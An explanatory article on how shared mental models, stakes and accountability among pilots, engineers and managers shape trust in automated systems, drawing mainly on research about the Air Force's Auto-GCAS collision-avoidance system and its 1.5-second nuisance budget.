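# How shared understanding among operators, engineers and managers affects trust in automated systems

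## What are shared mental models and trust in automation?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns how far people count on an automated system to do what they need, and whether they are right to. Much of the research is about operators, the people who use or supervise a system in its real task. Engineers, who design, build or test the system, and managers, who fund, direct or approve the programme behind it, also have to decide how far to trust it. The idea of a shared mental model comes from research on teams and describes how closely people agree in their understanding of a task, a machine or each other.

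The United States Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) briefly takes the controls of a fighter aircraft when it computes that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Suppose that on a test flight it pulls the aircraft up a second before the pilot meant to. To the pilot this is a nuisance activation, an intervention that came before he thought it necessary. The engineer sees in the flight data that the aircraft had crossed the design limit, and counts the flight as a success. The programme manager, who has a budget review coming, wants to know whether the system will save aircraft and whether pilots will leave it on. All three may agree about what happened in the air, but they differ over what the system is for and what the others will do with it. The pilot's irritation matters to the other two because he can often turn the system off. *Space Trusted Autonomy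 Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports one pilot's view that a single mistake by the automation would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

### Mental models, alone and shared

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system behaves, used to explain and predict what it does. It is simpler than the system and can be useful even when it is wrong. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, repeats the researcher Donald Norman's example of people who press the clear button on a calculator many more times than they need to. They get correct sums despite a false idea of how the machine works. Norman also distinguished between the system itself, the engineer's model of it in the design documents, and the model in the user's head. On the fighter, the software's actual behaviour, the intended behaviour described in the documents,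 and the pilot's feeling for when the pull-up will come can each differ from the others.

Research on team training produced the idea that people might share such models. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, developed a proposal that they had first made in 1990. A crew under time pressure cannot stop to confer. If its members have similar pictures of the job and of one another, each can predict what the others will need and act before anyone asks. They proposed that effective teams share as many as four models:

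- the equipment model, of the technology and how it works;
- the task model, of procedures, likely events and how to handle them;
- the team interaction model, of who is responsible for what and who talks to whom;
- the team model, of teammates' knowledge, skills, attitudes and weaknesses.

Later researchers often combine the four models into two, one for taskwork and one for teamwork. In the fighter example, the pilot's belief about when the system will act is part of his equipment model. The engineer's belief about how late pilots like to pull up is closer to a team model, although the engineer and the pilot may never have met.

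Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, tested the theory on 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions in a PC combat simulation. Pairs with more similar mental models of the task or the team worked together better and performed better. Similarity had no significant direct link with performance, but was linked to it indirectly through how well the pairs coordinated, cooperated and communicated.

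A team can agree on a mental model that is wrong. Agreement is enough when any convention will do, as when people avoid collisions in a corridor by all passing on the right. But a crew that agrees on the wrong figure for the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is in danger. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, measured agreement and accuracy separately in 71 combat teams of the Singapore Armed Forces. Agreement on taskwork correlated with the teams' rated performance at 0.29, and accuracy at 0.42. Each still predicted performance when the analysis included the other. Accurate teams also tended to agree (the correlation was 0.57), as one would expect, since people who all hold the correct model hold the same one.

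Two details of the study call for some caution. It counted a mental model as accurate if it was close to the averaged views of three army captains, so accuracy meant agreement with experts. Lim and Klein also expected agreement within a team to help more when the shared model was accurate, but they did not find this. The seemingly obvious danger of sharing a mistaken model therefore did not show up as a statistical interaction, though with 71 teams the study could easily have missed one.

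Team members can also share a mental model to different degrees. On average, two members of the same combat team had only about a fifth of the links in their taskwork models in common. Complete overlap is not a sensible aim for specialists, because a pilot doesn't need to know the control software line by line. The 2022 review describes research by Nancy Cooke and colleagues in which teams often became less specialised over time as members learned more about what the others' roles required. This change was associated with better performance.

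### From one team to three groups

All of this theory concerns people who do one task together. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) describe teams ranging from medical and military crews who act together under time pressure to knowledge-based teams such as software designers. Laboratory studies typically use two or three people and a simple task. The Singaporean soldiers trained in teams of seven or eight that stayed together for two years.

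Operators, engineers and managers often have different employers, and an engineer may choose a limit years before the flight on which it matters. This changes how shared understanding could help them. The original argument for shared mental models depended on teams having no time to talk. An engineer and a pilot usually have plenty of time to talk during development but may have no occasion to, and once the aircraft is in a dive, the engineer can no longer explain or correct anything. Each still has to predict the other, the engineer by guessing how pilots will fly and the pilot by guessing what the engineer allowed for, but their actions affect each other through the machine. Results from small teams therefore give a reason to look for similar effects across the three groups, but they fall well short of showing that such effects exist. Lim and Klein raised a related possibility, that some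 teams may need a further model of their customers' demands and priorities, but did not test it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in an uncertain situation where one is vulnerable. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that they will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Both definitions require that the person who trusts has something to lose.

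Mental models help people predict what a system will do, but trust involves more than prediction. Understanding a system better can therefore lower trust in it, sometimes rightly. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff can predict exactly how he will react, so they keep bad news from him. Similarly, a pilot might learn exactly when the collision-avoidance system will act, conclude that it acts too early, and trust it less than he did when he knew less about it.

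Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its advice. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, so other factors also affect whether a person relies on the system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Hobbs and colleagues note the opposite case, in which people with a very high workload rely on an automated assistant they do not trust. Similarly, a pilot who leaves a safety system on because regulations require it is relying on it, but this is poor evidence that he trusts it.

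A system's trustworthiness is how well it performs the tasks people rely on it to do. Hobbs and colleagues use a definition that also includes the system's authority and the possible consequences of its actions. By that standard, the same software might be trustworthy enough to sound a warning but not to fly the aircraft. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is likely to lead to misuse, which means relying on automation where it is unfit. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground because its crew did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. This is called disuse, and it is likely when people trust a system less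 than its abilities warrant.

A single overall level of trust can hide differences in how a person trusts a system, so Lee and See add two concepts. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in the system's capability. Specificity is how far that trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. A pilot who trusts a pull-up system over open desert but trusts it less in a narrow valley has fairly specific trust. Whether that trust is also well calibrated depends on what the system can do in valleys.

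All this assumes that someone can say what the system is fit for, which is feasible for a device with one narrow job. Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, point out that more capable AI has made it harder to apply the older picture of a human supervising a machine on a well-defined task.

Operators' misuse and disuse of automation often stem from decisions made by designers and managers. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who set out the two terms in a review of how people use automation, added a third, abuse, for cases in which designers automate a function and managers introduce it without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can in turn promote misuse and disuse. They trace much disuse to false alarms, and many of those to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If one manoeuvre in a thousand would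 end in a crash into the ground, an alarm that catches 99% of those and sounds wrongly on 1% of the safe ones will sound, over a thousand manoeuvres, about once for a real danger and about ten times falsely. An engineer could correctly describe this alarm as 99% accurate even though about ten of every eleven alarms a pilot hears are false.

### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of reasons for trusting a person to ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See use performance, process and purpose for automation, and match the two sets as follows.

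| Trust in a person | Trust in automation | In the collision-avoidance example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill in a particular domain | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably | The record of recoveries and nuisance activations |
| Integrity: keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts | Process: how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | How the system computes the last safe moment to pull up |
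| Benevolence: wanting to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit | Purpose: why the designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent | Whether it exists to save the pilot, and in which kinds of flying |

The terms in the top row match closely. Ability and performance are both specific to a task, and a good record on one task is weak evidence of how well a person or system will do another. The terms in the middle row match less closely. People show integrity by keeping to their principles when they would gain by breaking them, but software isn't tempted to break its rules. A pilot can still doubt whether the program's rules are good ones for the dive he is in, and to judge that he has to understand them at least roughly.

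The parallel in the bottom row nearly fails, because benevolence depends on intentions and automation has none of its own. Lee and See answer that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and that operators will often credit it with a purpose only if somebody has told them what the designers meant it to do. This is where the theory most clearly allows the engineer and the manager to affect the pilot's trust, since a pilot who wonders whether the system is on his side is really wondering about the people behind it. The definition that Mayer and colleagues give also ties trust to people, because it covers only parties whom the trusting person sees as acting with volition. Read strictly, it applies to the engineer but not the software. Their model also describes one individual trusting another, so applying it to pilots or managers as groups already extends it beyond what it was meant to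 describe.

Trust between people is mutual, unlike trust in machines. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller actually ran the pump in both cases. Participants' beliefs about how trustworthy they appeared affected their willingness to hand over control to the supposed colleague, but not to the machine.

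Trust in automation can also develop in a different order from trust between people. Mayer and colleagues expect evidence of benevolence to build up slowly as two people get to know each other. With automation, purpose may come first, because operators are often told why a system was built long before they see it work. According to Lee and See, trust that rests on a single ground tends to be more fragile than trust that rests on several. A pilot who knows only that the system has worked so far has little basis for interpreting its first mistake. If he also knows how it decides and why the engineers set the limit where they did, he can judge whether the mistake was a one-off or a sign of further problems.

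### Trusting colleagues, agreeing with them and being right

The groups may trust each other, understand the system in the same way, or have good reason to trust it, but none of these guarantees the others. A pilot may trust the engineers completely, never ask for details, and believe that the system covers situations they left out. Engineers and managers who have fallen out over money may still correctly agree on what the software can do. All three groups could also get on very well and agree on every point, yet be wrong about how the aircraft behaves at low speed.

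Shared understanding and trust in automation are easily treated as one question because the most hopeful claim in this field links them. Hobbs and colleagues, summarising earlier work on aerospace automation, write that mutual understanding among operators, engineers and managers produced trust between people, which led to greater trust in the system. Greater trust is an improvement only where there was too little before. Lee and See cite a finding by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller that what people hear from others can change how they respond to an alarm even when its error rate stays the same. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the delay.

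## What does each group answer for, stand to lose and expect?

Pilots, engineers and managers can read the same flight report and worry about different things. Hobbs and colleagues sort these worries into accountability (what someone in the role answers for), vulnerability (what they stand to lose if the system fails) and expectation (what they assume the system or its users will do). They credit the scheme to a 2017 study of Auto-GCAS by Nhut Ho and colleagues.

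| Role | Accountability | Vulnerability | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Successful missions | Failure | The automation will perform acceptably |
| Engineer | Designing the system to perform well | Backlash from managers and operators if the design is poor | People will use the system as its designer intended |
| Manager | Achieving the larger mission goals for the system | Losing the resources to finish designing and evaluating it | The system will meet the needs of the mission |

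Operators answer for the mission. A fighter pilot on a low bombing run has to reach the target, and an unneeded automatic pull-up can spoil the run without harming anyone. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that test pilots and ordinary F-16 pilots alike dislike such nuisance activations. For a pilot, failure could mean a wasted flight, a damaged career or death. A pilot may also find a pull-up unacceptable even when the engineer counts it as a success.

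Engineers answer for the design. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (2014), Niedober, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed Auto-GCAS engineers, who said their profession made them responsible for the operator's safety. The engineers said they were especially meticulous in collecting and analysing data, and withheld trust until the data justified it, because test pilots fly a new system at its limits while the engineers stay on the ground.

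The table lists backlash as the engineer's vulnerability. If a badly chosen limit causes repeated nuisance activations, pilots complain, and managers ask why they paid for something that pilots switch off. But "backlash" seems too narrow for what these engineers described, because someone who feels responsible for a test pilot's life has a great deal to lose if the pilot dies, even if nobody blames them for it.

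Engineers also have to make assumptions about how people will use a system, and these may be wrong. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a study by Nordhoff and colleagues based on 103 interviews with users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Some drivers got round the cars' check that their hands were on the wheel, knowingly breaking the conditions of use. Others used the system in unsafe settings because they were inexperienced or unclear about its limits.

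Managers answer for whether the programme delivers what the organisation wants, and they can lose its funding. Niedober and colleagues report that by 1996 the Air Force had run out of funds for developing Auto-GCAS, so the team found a partner in Sweden. A version covering the full range of flight conditions flew in 1998. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense required the armed services to halve their mishaps, and a business case prepared in 2005–06 concluded that fighter aircraft could meet that target only with Auto-GCAS. A defence safety council then provided $2.5 million to start a new programme. The order had made managers answerable for reducing mishaps, which made it much easier to fund a system that had already flown.

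Koltai and colleagues found that combat systems often took priority over safety systems for funding. Supporters of Auto-GCAS therefore had to argue that it met "the needs of the mission", and they presented it as an improvement to both combat and safety.

People do not always fit into one group. One of the 15 engineers in the study by Niedober and colleagues had worked on the business case, and some of the officials who decide whether to buy such systems are former pilots.

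### Others with something at risk

*Autonomy, Trust, and Transportation* (Lacher, Grabowski and Cook, 2014) gives a longer list of people with a stake in an autonomous system. Hobbs and colleagues summarise what each stands to lose.

| Stakeholder | What is at risk |
|---|---|
| Researcher | Reputation |
| Regulator | Reputation, job security, public trust |
| Creator who implements the design | Reputation, job security, investors' finances |
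| Insurer | Job security, company finances |
| Acquirer | Mission effectiveness, the organisation's finances, job security |
| Commander or supervisor | Job security, mission effectiveness, personal safety, personal finances |
| Operator | Job security, mission effectiveness, personal safety, personal finances |
| Patron | Personal finances, property |
| Community | Personal safety, property, finances |

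A regulator who approves a system that later kills someone may lose the public's confidence in every other approval. An insurer who misjudges the risk loses the company's money. People who live under a flight path may lose their homes or their lives, though they have no say in whether the pilot switches the system on. Operators and commanders are the only other groups on the list whose personal safety is at stake.

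The list gives the kinds of loss but not their size, so operators and commanders have identical entries even though a commander at a desk faces much less physical danger than a pilot in a dive. The right list also depends on the mission. For scientific spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues add the mission's science team and the wider scientific community, whose conclusions could be wrong if the onboard software biased the data.

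A claim that people trust a system is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people. Tate (2021) similarly argues in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* that discussions of trust need to distinguish whose trust is required.

### How the same facts lead to different decisions

The groups disagree partly because they see different evidence. MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), an update of Lacher and colleagues' framework, describes three influences on how people perceive a system: the evidence they observe, the evidence others present to them, and their own viewpoint, which includes their experience and professional culture. A pilot feels the pull-up, while the engineer may know it from sensor readings and the manager from a line in a briefing. Showing all of them the same evidence could reduce the disagreement.

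It need not close it, because they would still have different things to lose. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe trust as a judgement about whether the benefits outweigh the risk. A simple calculation makes the point clearer. Suppose that relying on a system brings a gain *G* if it succeeds and a loss *L* if it fails, while not relying on it brings neither. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected result of relying is

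*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*), so that fraction is the break-even chance of success. The stakes below are invented. They give everyone the same gain but assume that the operator loses most from a failure and the manager least, perhaps because he can spread the loss over a whole fleet.

| Role | Gain *G* | Loss *L* | Threshold *L*/(*G* + *L*) | Expected result if *p* = 0.96 |
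|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| Engineer | 1 | 19 | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| Operator | 1 | 49 | 0.98 | −1.00 |

Now suppose all three correctly agree that the chance of success is 0.96. The manager and the engineer would rely on the system and the operator would not, so sharing an accurate model of the system does not make them equally willing to rely on it. Another briefing about the software would not change the operator's mind, since he already accepts the figure. He would rely on the system if the engineers raised the chance of success to 0.99, or if someone reduced what he stood to lose.

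The example also complicates the idea of trust calibration. If trust means a belief about how well the system works, all three people are calibrated. But an observer who looked only at behaviour might conclude that the pilot trusted the system too little, and the manager might call the pilot's refusal disuse. MITRE advises that trust should not exceed trustworthiness, which it defines partly by the consequences of the system's actions. Those consequences differ from person to person, so a system could be trustworthy enough for the manager to rely on but not for the pilot.

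Official risk scales can hide this kind of disagreement. Hobbs and colleagues reproduce a NASA scale whose lowest category of likelihood, "not likely", covers every chance up to 20%. The chances of failure at the three thresholds in the example (10%, 5% and 2%) all fall in that category, so the three people could sign the same risk assessment and still make different decisions. The same paper reproduces the American military's severity scale, which puts both a death and a loss of $10 million or more in its worst category. An organisation may need a common scale like this, but the pilot has no reason to regard the two losses as equal.

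The order of the thresholds depends on the invented numbers, especially the assumption that everyone has the same gain. A system that prevents crashes could save the pilot's life, so he may have more to gain than the others. If his gain were 5 instead of 1, his threshold would fall from 0.98 to about 0.91, and at 0.96 he would rely on the system too. Pilots may therefore be keener on a safety system than their managers are, especially if they believe they might one day need it. The calculation also assumes that people know their stakes and weigh them consistently, which is optimistic.

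Designers can partly allow for different stakes. Hobbs and colleagues suggest letting operators switch between modes with different safety margins, and testing more rigorously where an application can tolerate less risk.

### When the operator takes the blame

Part of what an operator stands to lose comes from blame, and other people decide how much blame he faces. Suppose 30 of the pilot's 49 invented units of loss came from the damage to his career if investigators blamed him for a failure he could not have prevented. A credible promise not to blame him for such a failure would cut his loss to 19 units and his threshold to 0.95. He would then rely on the system at a 0.96 chance of success, even though nobody had changed the software or told him anything new about it.

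In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named the position of an operator who is blamed for a system over which he had limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. An operator in this position may still be at fault. The Air France crew made serious errors at the controls after the autopilot disconnected, but the design of the automation had shaped the situation they suddenly faced.

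A white paper from Data & Society, a research institute, found a similar pattern in the history of autopilots and cruise control. Attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more human tasks.

A car with partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, can steer and control its speed, but the driver must supervise it continuously. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that these drivers carry legal and moral responsibility without enough information, training or control to manage the risks. They cite work by Beckers and colleagues on drivers who are blamed for crashes they could do little to prevent. But responsibility is often shared. In 2018 the Apple engineer Walter Huang died when his Tesla, with driver assistance on, drifted into a damaged highway barrier. Investigators pointed both to gaps in the system's design and to Huang's over-reliance on it.

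Mukherjee and colleagues describe a legal proposal by Rachum-Twaig and Perl that would tie the driver's responsibility more closely to what he could have known. The human driver would have a new role, "supervisor", and his liability would depend on whether the system had supplied adequate alerts and information. The manufacturer would then have a reason to care about what the driver understood.

Operators who expect to carry the consequences may also work around a system's faults, which can affect what engineers learn. Mukherjee and colleagues describe Chu and colleagues' study of 26 safety drivers, who sit in self-driving cars so that they can intervene. The drivers took over early, braked in anticipation and exchanged tips with one another to cope with faulty algorithms and unpredictable behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues also cite Jack Stilgoe's observation that such workarounds can hide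 design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. An engineer who sees only that the cars did not crash would think better of the software than the drivers do.

### Careful or merely defensive?

Operators should still be accountable for some things. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking, suggest that accountability can make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave participants simulated flight tasks and an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission, in which they missed a problem the aid had failed to report, and fewer errors of commission, in which they followed the aid against better evidence. The benefit evidently depended on what people were accountable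 for, and operators accountable only for speed would have little reason to check the machine.

In an earlier experiment, however, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator made no significant difference to their performance. Professionals may already feel so accountable for their flying that an experimenter's instructions add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. That comparison came from analysis after the fact, so it cannot establish that feeling accountable caused the checking; conscientious pilots might be more likely to do both.

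Accountability can also lead people to look for the choice that is easiest to defend. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on judgement and concluded that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and whose views they do not know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to agree with it. People who commit to a decision before learning that they must justify it tend to defend what they have done.

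A pilot who knows that his commander wants the collision-avoidance system on may therefore leave it on without considering whether it suits the flight. If he expects criticism for every unexplained pull-up, he may switch it off with as little thought.

Engineers can be defensive too. If they fear blame for a crash more than complaints about nuisance activations, the safe choice for them is to make the system act early, and pilots may respond by turning it off. The order of the Auto-GCAS programme's design requirements, which Hobbs and Li describe, was a partial safeguard against this. The system was first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and then to prevent collisions. An engineer could cite that written order to justify making the system wait until the last moment.

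## How was the Air Force collision-avoidance study done, and what did it find?

The Auto-GCAS engineers were trying to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot does not notice the danger or cannot act in time. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, name two ways this can happen in military flying. The pilot can lose track of which way is up, or faint from the forces of a hard manoeuvre.

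Earlier systems warned pilots and relied on them to act. Niedober and colleagues credit such systems with a significant fall in these crashes, but the business case for fighter aircraft found that the accident rate had not changed despite the addition of many ground-warning systems. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may misread it or make the wrong manoeuvre. Pilots also tend to turn off a system that warns them too often.

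### How the system works

Auto-GCAS makes the recovery itself. Niedober and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The system finds the aircraft's position with an inertial navigation system, which tracks movement using onboard sensors, and places it on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground, given where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
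4. It compares the projected path with that profile to see whether a collision is imminent.
5. If so, it waits until the last moment, rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

The first version of Auto-GCAS, begun in 1984, had no map and used a radar altimeter, which measures an aircraft's height above the ground directly below it. It covered only part of the F-16's range of flight conditions. Digital maps were introduced between 1990 and 1992, but Auto-GCAS remained a support system for other tests on an experimental F-16 and did not get its own development programme until 1998. Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, reports that the Air Force brought it into the fleet in September 2014. The following February, press reports credited it with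 saving its first F-16, in Syria.

The design requirements ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" above "avoid collision", so the engineers could not aim to prevent every crash. If the system could prevent a rare kind of crash only by pulling up early on many safe flights, they should not try to prevent that kind of crash.

According to Koltai and colleagues, the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record. Lyons and colleagues describe the same figure as the system's reliability, but a pilot would take reliability to include how often the system pulls up unnecessarily. The 98% figure doesn't measure that, so the engineers needed a separate standard for nuisance activations.

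### Where the 1.5 seconds came from

To set that standard, the Auto-GCAS engineers had to decide what counted as too early. They measured the margin in time. Previous designers had used height above the ground, but the same height can give a pilot very different amounts of time. If a system starts its recovery 300 metres above the lowest height from which the aircraft could still pull out, an aircraft descending at 200 metres a second would use up that margin in 1.5 seconds. At 60 metres a second it would take five seconds, and the pilot would reasonably feel that the system had interfered unnecessarily.

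In a series of flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and began to pull up by hand when they were no longer comfortable continuing. They then rated how anxious they had felt at that moment, which helped the researchers tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

The team concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was both aggressive and timely. An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A timely one starts late enough not to annoy the pilot but early enough to miss the ground. The engineers found that pilots would accept a recovery that began up to about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which an aggressive one would just clear the terrain, an interval they called the nuisance budget. Niedober and colleagues argue that the same 1.5 seconds should hold for every aircraft, because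 the last moment already depends on how quickly a particular aircraft can roll and climb.

The budget also limited how inaccurate the system could be. Terrain maps contain errors, as do the sensors that place the aircraft on the map and the model that predicts the recovery, and to be safe the system has to start early enough to allow for all of them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the errors together could use up 1.2 seconds. A recovery that began 1.2 seconds early would be both safe and acceptable to pilots. If the errors could use up 1.8 seconds, no setting would be both, because starting 1.8 seconds early would annoy pilots and starting 1.5 seconds early might not keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Pilots' acceptance of the system therefore depended partly on the quality of its map.

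Niedober and colleagues use the same budget to argue that a warning could never have been enough. Earlier research had found that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least 2 seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. A useful warning must therefore come at least 2 seconds before the last moment when recovery is possible, half a second earlier than the budget allows. They conclude that nobody can design a warning system without nuisance warnings, and that the designers had to remove the pilot's reaction time by automating the recovery.

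The arithmetic is right, but the argument takes a limit that pilots had set for recoveries and applies it to warnings. A pilot who hears a tone still has control of the aircraft, so he might tolerate a tone that comes half a second early more readily than a pull-up that starts half a second early. Pilots' habit of turning off warning systems suggests that they will tolerate only so much, but it doesn't show that their limit for warnings is 1.5 seconds. The case for automation doesn't depend on this argument, though, because a pilot who has fainted can't respond to any warning.

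### How the researchers studied the people

Nhut Ho, a professor of mechanical engineering at California State University, Northridge, led the study from 2012 to 2014, with funding from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. His team treated the test pilots, the engineers and the managers as three linked cases. They chose Auto-GCAS partly because it takes control from the user so forcefully and partly because they could examine 30 years of its history.

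Koltai and colleagues adapted their method from the sociologist Michael Burawoy's 1991 book *Ethnography Unbound*. As they present it, a researcher should enter a group's world to learn how its members see things, and also use surveys, which reach more people and allow comparison between groups. In an earlier version of their paper, they give more weight to Burawoy's advice to connect everyday life with larger institutions. The institutions relevant to a pilot's trust in the software included the Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

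The team divided into two groups. One reviewed research on trust in automation, the history of Auto-GCAS and the organisations behind it, and the team drew hypotheses from this reading. The other prepared the survey and interview questions. For the survey and interviews, the team followed grounded theory, in which researchers gather data before forming hypotheses from the patterns in it. Participants completed a questionnaire, and interviewers followed up on their answers. Researchers also took notes while watching people at work.

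They then labelled the material by theme in a program called NVivo and looked for trends and for the events and people that had shaped trust in the system. Next they checked whether the hypotheses from the fieldwork agreed with those from the literature. They planned to finish by comparing the three cases.

The fieldwork and the literature agree, but the same team handled both and coded its literature review along with the interviews and field notes. What the researchers had read could easily have affected what they noticed, which weakens the support this agreement provides.

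### Getting access to the pilots

Test pilots are few, busy and close-knit, and the researchers knew little about them at first. The researchers could not pay participants, who took part as on-duty Air Force personnel. They were based in Los Angeles, while the pilots worked as far away as Arlington, Virginia. Government contacts got the researchers into four air bases and arranged for them to follow test missions from the first briefing to the debriefing. The researchers also learned the pilots' technical language, which they believe helped win the pilots' respect.

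The researchers had to change their plans during the study. They had intended to interview each pilot for two hours, but pilots could not spare the time. Instead, pilots filled in an online questionnaire when it suited them and then gave an interview of about an hour, though Lyons and colleagues report that the interviews lasted between 20 and 60 minutes, with two to four interviewers present. The team had planned to observe only test missions but ended up also attending test pilots' conferences, meals and after-work gatherings.

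Fifteen test pilots took part, 14 men and one woman. They were aged 28 to 65, and all were white and born in the United States. Each had flown Auto-GCAS at least once, and they had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years. Fifteen engineers, including one woman, completed the survey, and 12 of them also gave interviews. Thirteen of the 15 were flight test engineers, whose involvement ranged from one to 20 years.

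The contacts who gave the researchers access also helped recruit the pilots, so pilots who had fallen out with the programme may have been less likely to be included. The research team also had ties to the programme. Mark Skoog of NASA, a co-author of both the pilot and the engineer papers, had earlier written about the terrain data that Auto-GCAS uses. These ties probably made the study possible, but they also gave participants a reason to be polite about the system. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that relying on people who had developed and tested Auto-GCAS may have biased the results in its favour.

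The team wanted to include foreign pilots who had flown with the system but could not recruit any. A few of the American participants suggested that pilots might comply with the system more readily if they came from countries where ground controllers direct the flying or where people value conformity more. Koltai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and the support for it is weak because it rests on the opinions of a few Americans and no foreign pilots took part.

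### What the groups thought of one another

Most of the test pilots "strongly agreed" with survey statements that they had good working relationships with the engineers and managers. In interviews, they said they trusted both teams, thought them competent and could speak honestly with them. The researchers saw the same respect when they watched the groups together. Most engineers agreed or strongly agreed that the pilots, managers and fellow engineers they worked with were competent and professional.

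Some pilots said that their good opinion of the people who built Auto-GCAS had raised their trust in it before they flew it. This is the study's most direct evidence that trust in people can affect trust in a machine. But Koltai and colleagues do not say how many pilots reported this, and all the pilots gave their accounts after flying the system. Seeing it work may have improved their opinion of its makers, and they may have misremembered holding that opinion from the start. The study also had no comparison group, such as a similar project whose pilots and engineers disliked each other. Koltai and colleagues accept that their data cannot establish what caused what.

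Lyons and colleagues used the same pilots' answers to work out what had shaped their trust in Auto-GCAS. The main factor was that the system avoided false alarms, and the second was knowing that it was reliable. Pilots also liked being able to anticipate when it would act, and they recognised its wings-level, 5 g pull-up from their training. In interviews with the team, pilots had said that the system did not act sooner than they would have themselves.

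Most of the questions in the pilots' survey were about the engineers and managers, and Lyons and colleagues left these out as beyond the scope of their article. Their analysis suggests that false alarms mattered more to pilots than overall reliability, but without those questions it can't show whether either mattered more than pilots' opinion of the engineers.

### Did the engineers understand the pilots?

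The researchers asked both groups for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in Auto-GCAS, using a ten-point scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 7, the computer does the whole job and must then tell the human what it did. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the human. The engineers also predicted how pilots would answer.

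| Question | Share choosing level 7 |
|---|---|
| Engineers, for themselves | 80% |
| Engineers, predicting the pilots' answer | 46% |
| Pilots, for themselves | 64% or 65% |

The last row has two figures because Koltai and colleagues report 64% and Niedober and colleagues report 65%. The first figure would fit nine pilots out of 14, or seven out of 11. No whole number of pilots out of 15 or fewer gives a percentage that rounds to 65%, so the second figure is probably a mistake. The difference doesn't affect the result, but these percentages describe so few pilots that one pilot's answer could change the figure by about seven percentage points.

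Koltai and colleagues were surprised that fighter pilots would accept so much automation, since they are trained to rely on themselves. They suggest that the pilots came to accept it through long and positive experience with the system, and note that those with the least exposure chose the lowest levels of automation. That pattern fits their explanation, but pilots who disliked automation may also have spent less time on the project.

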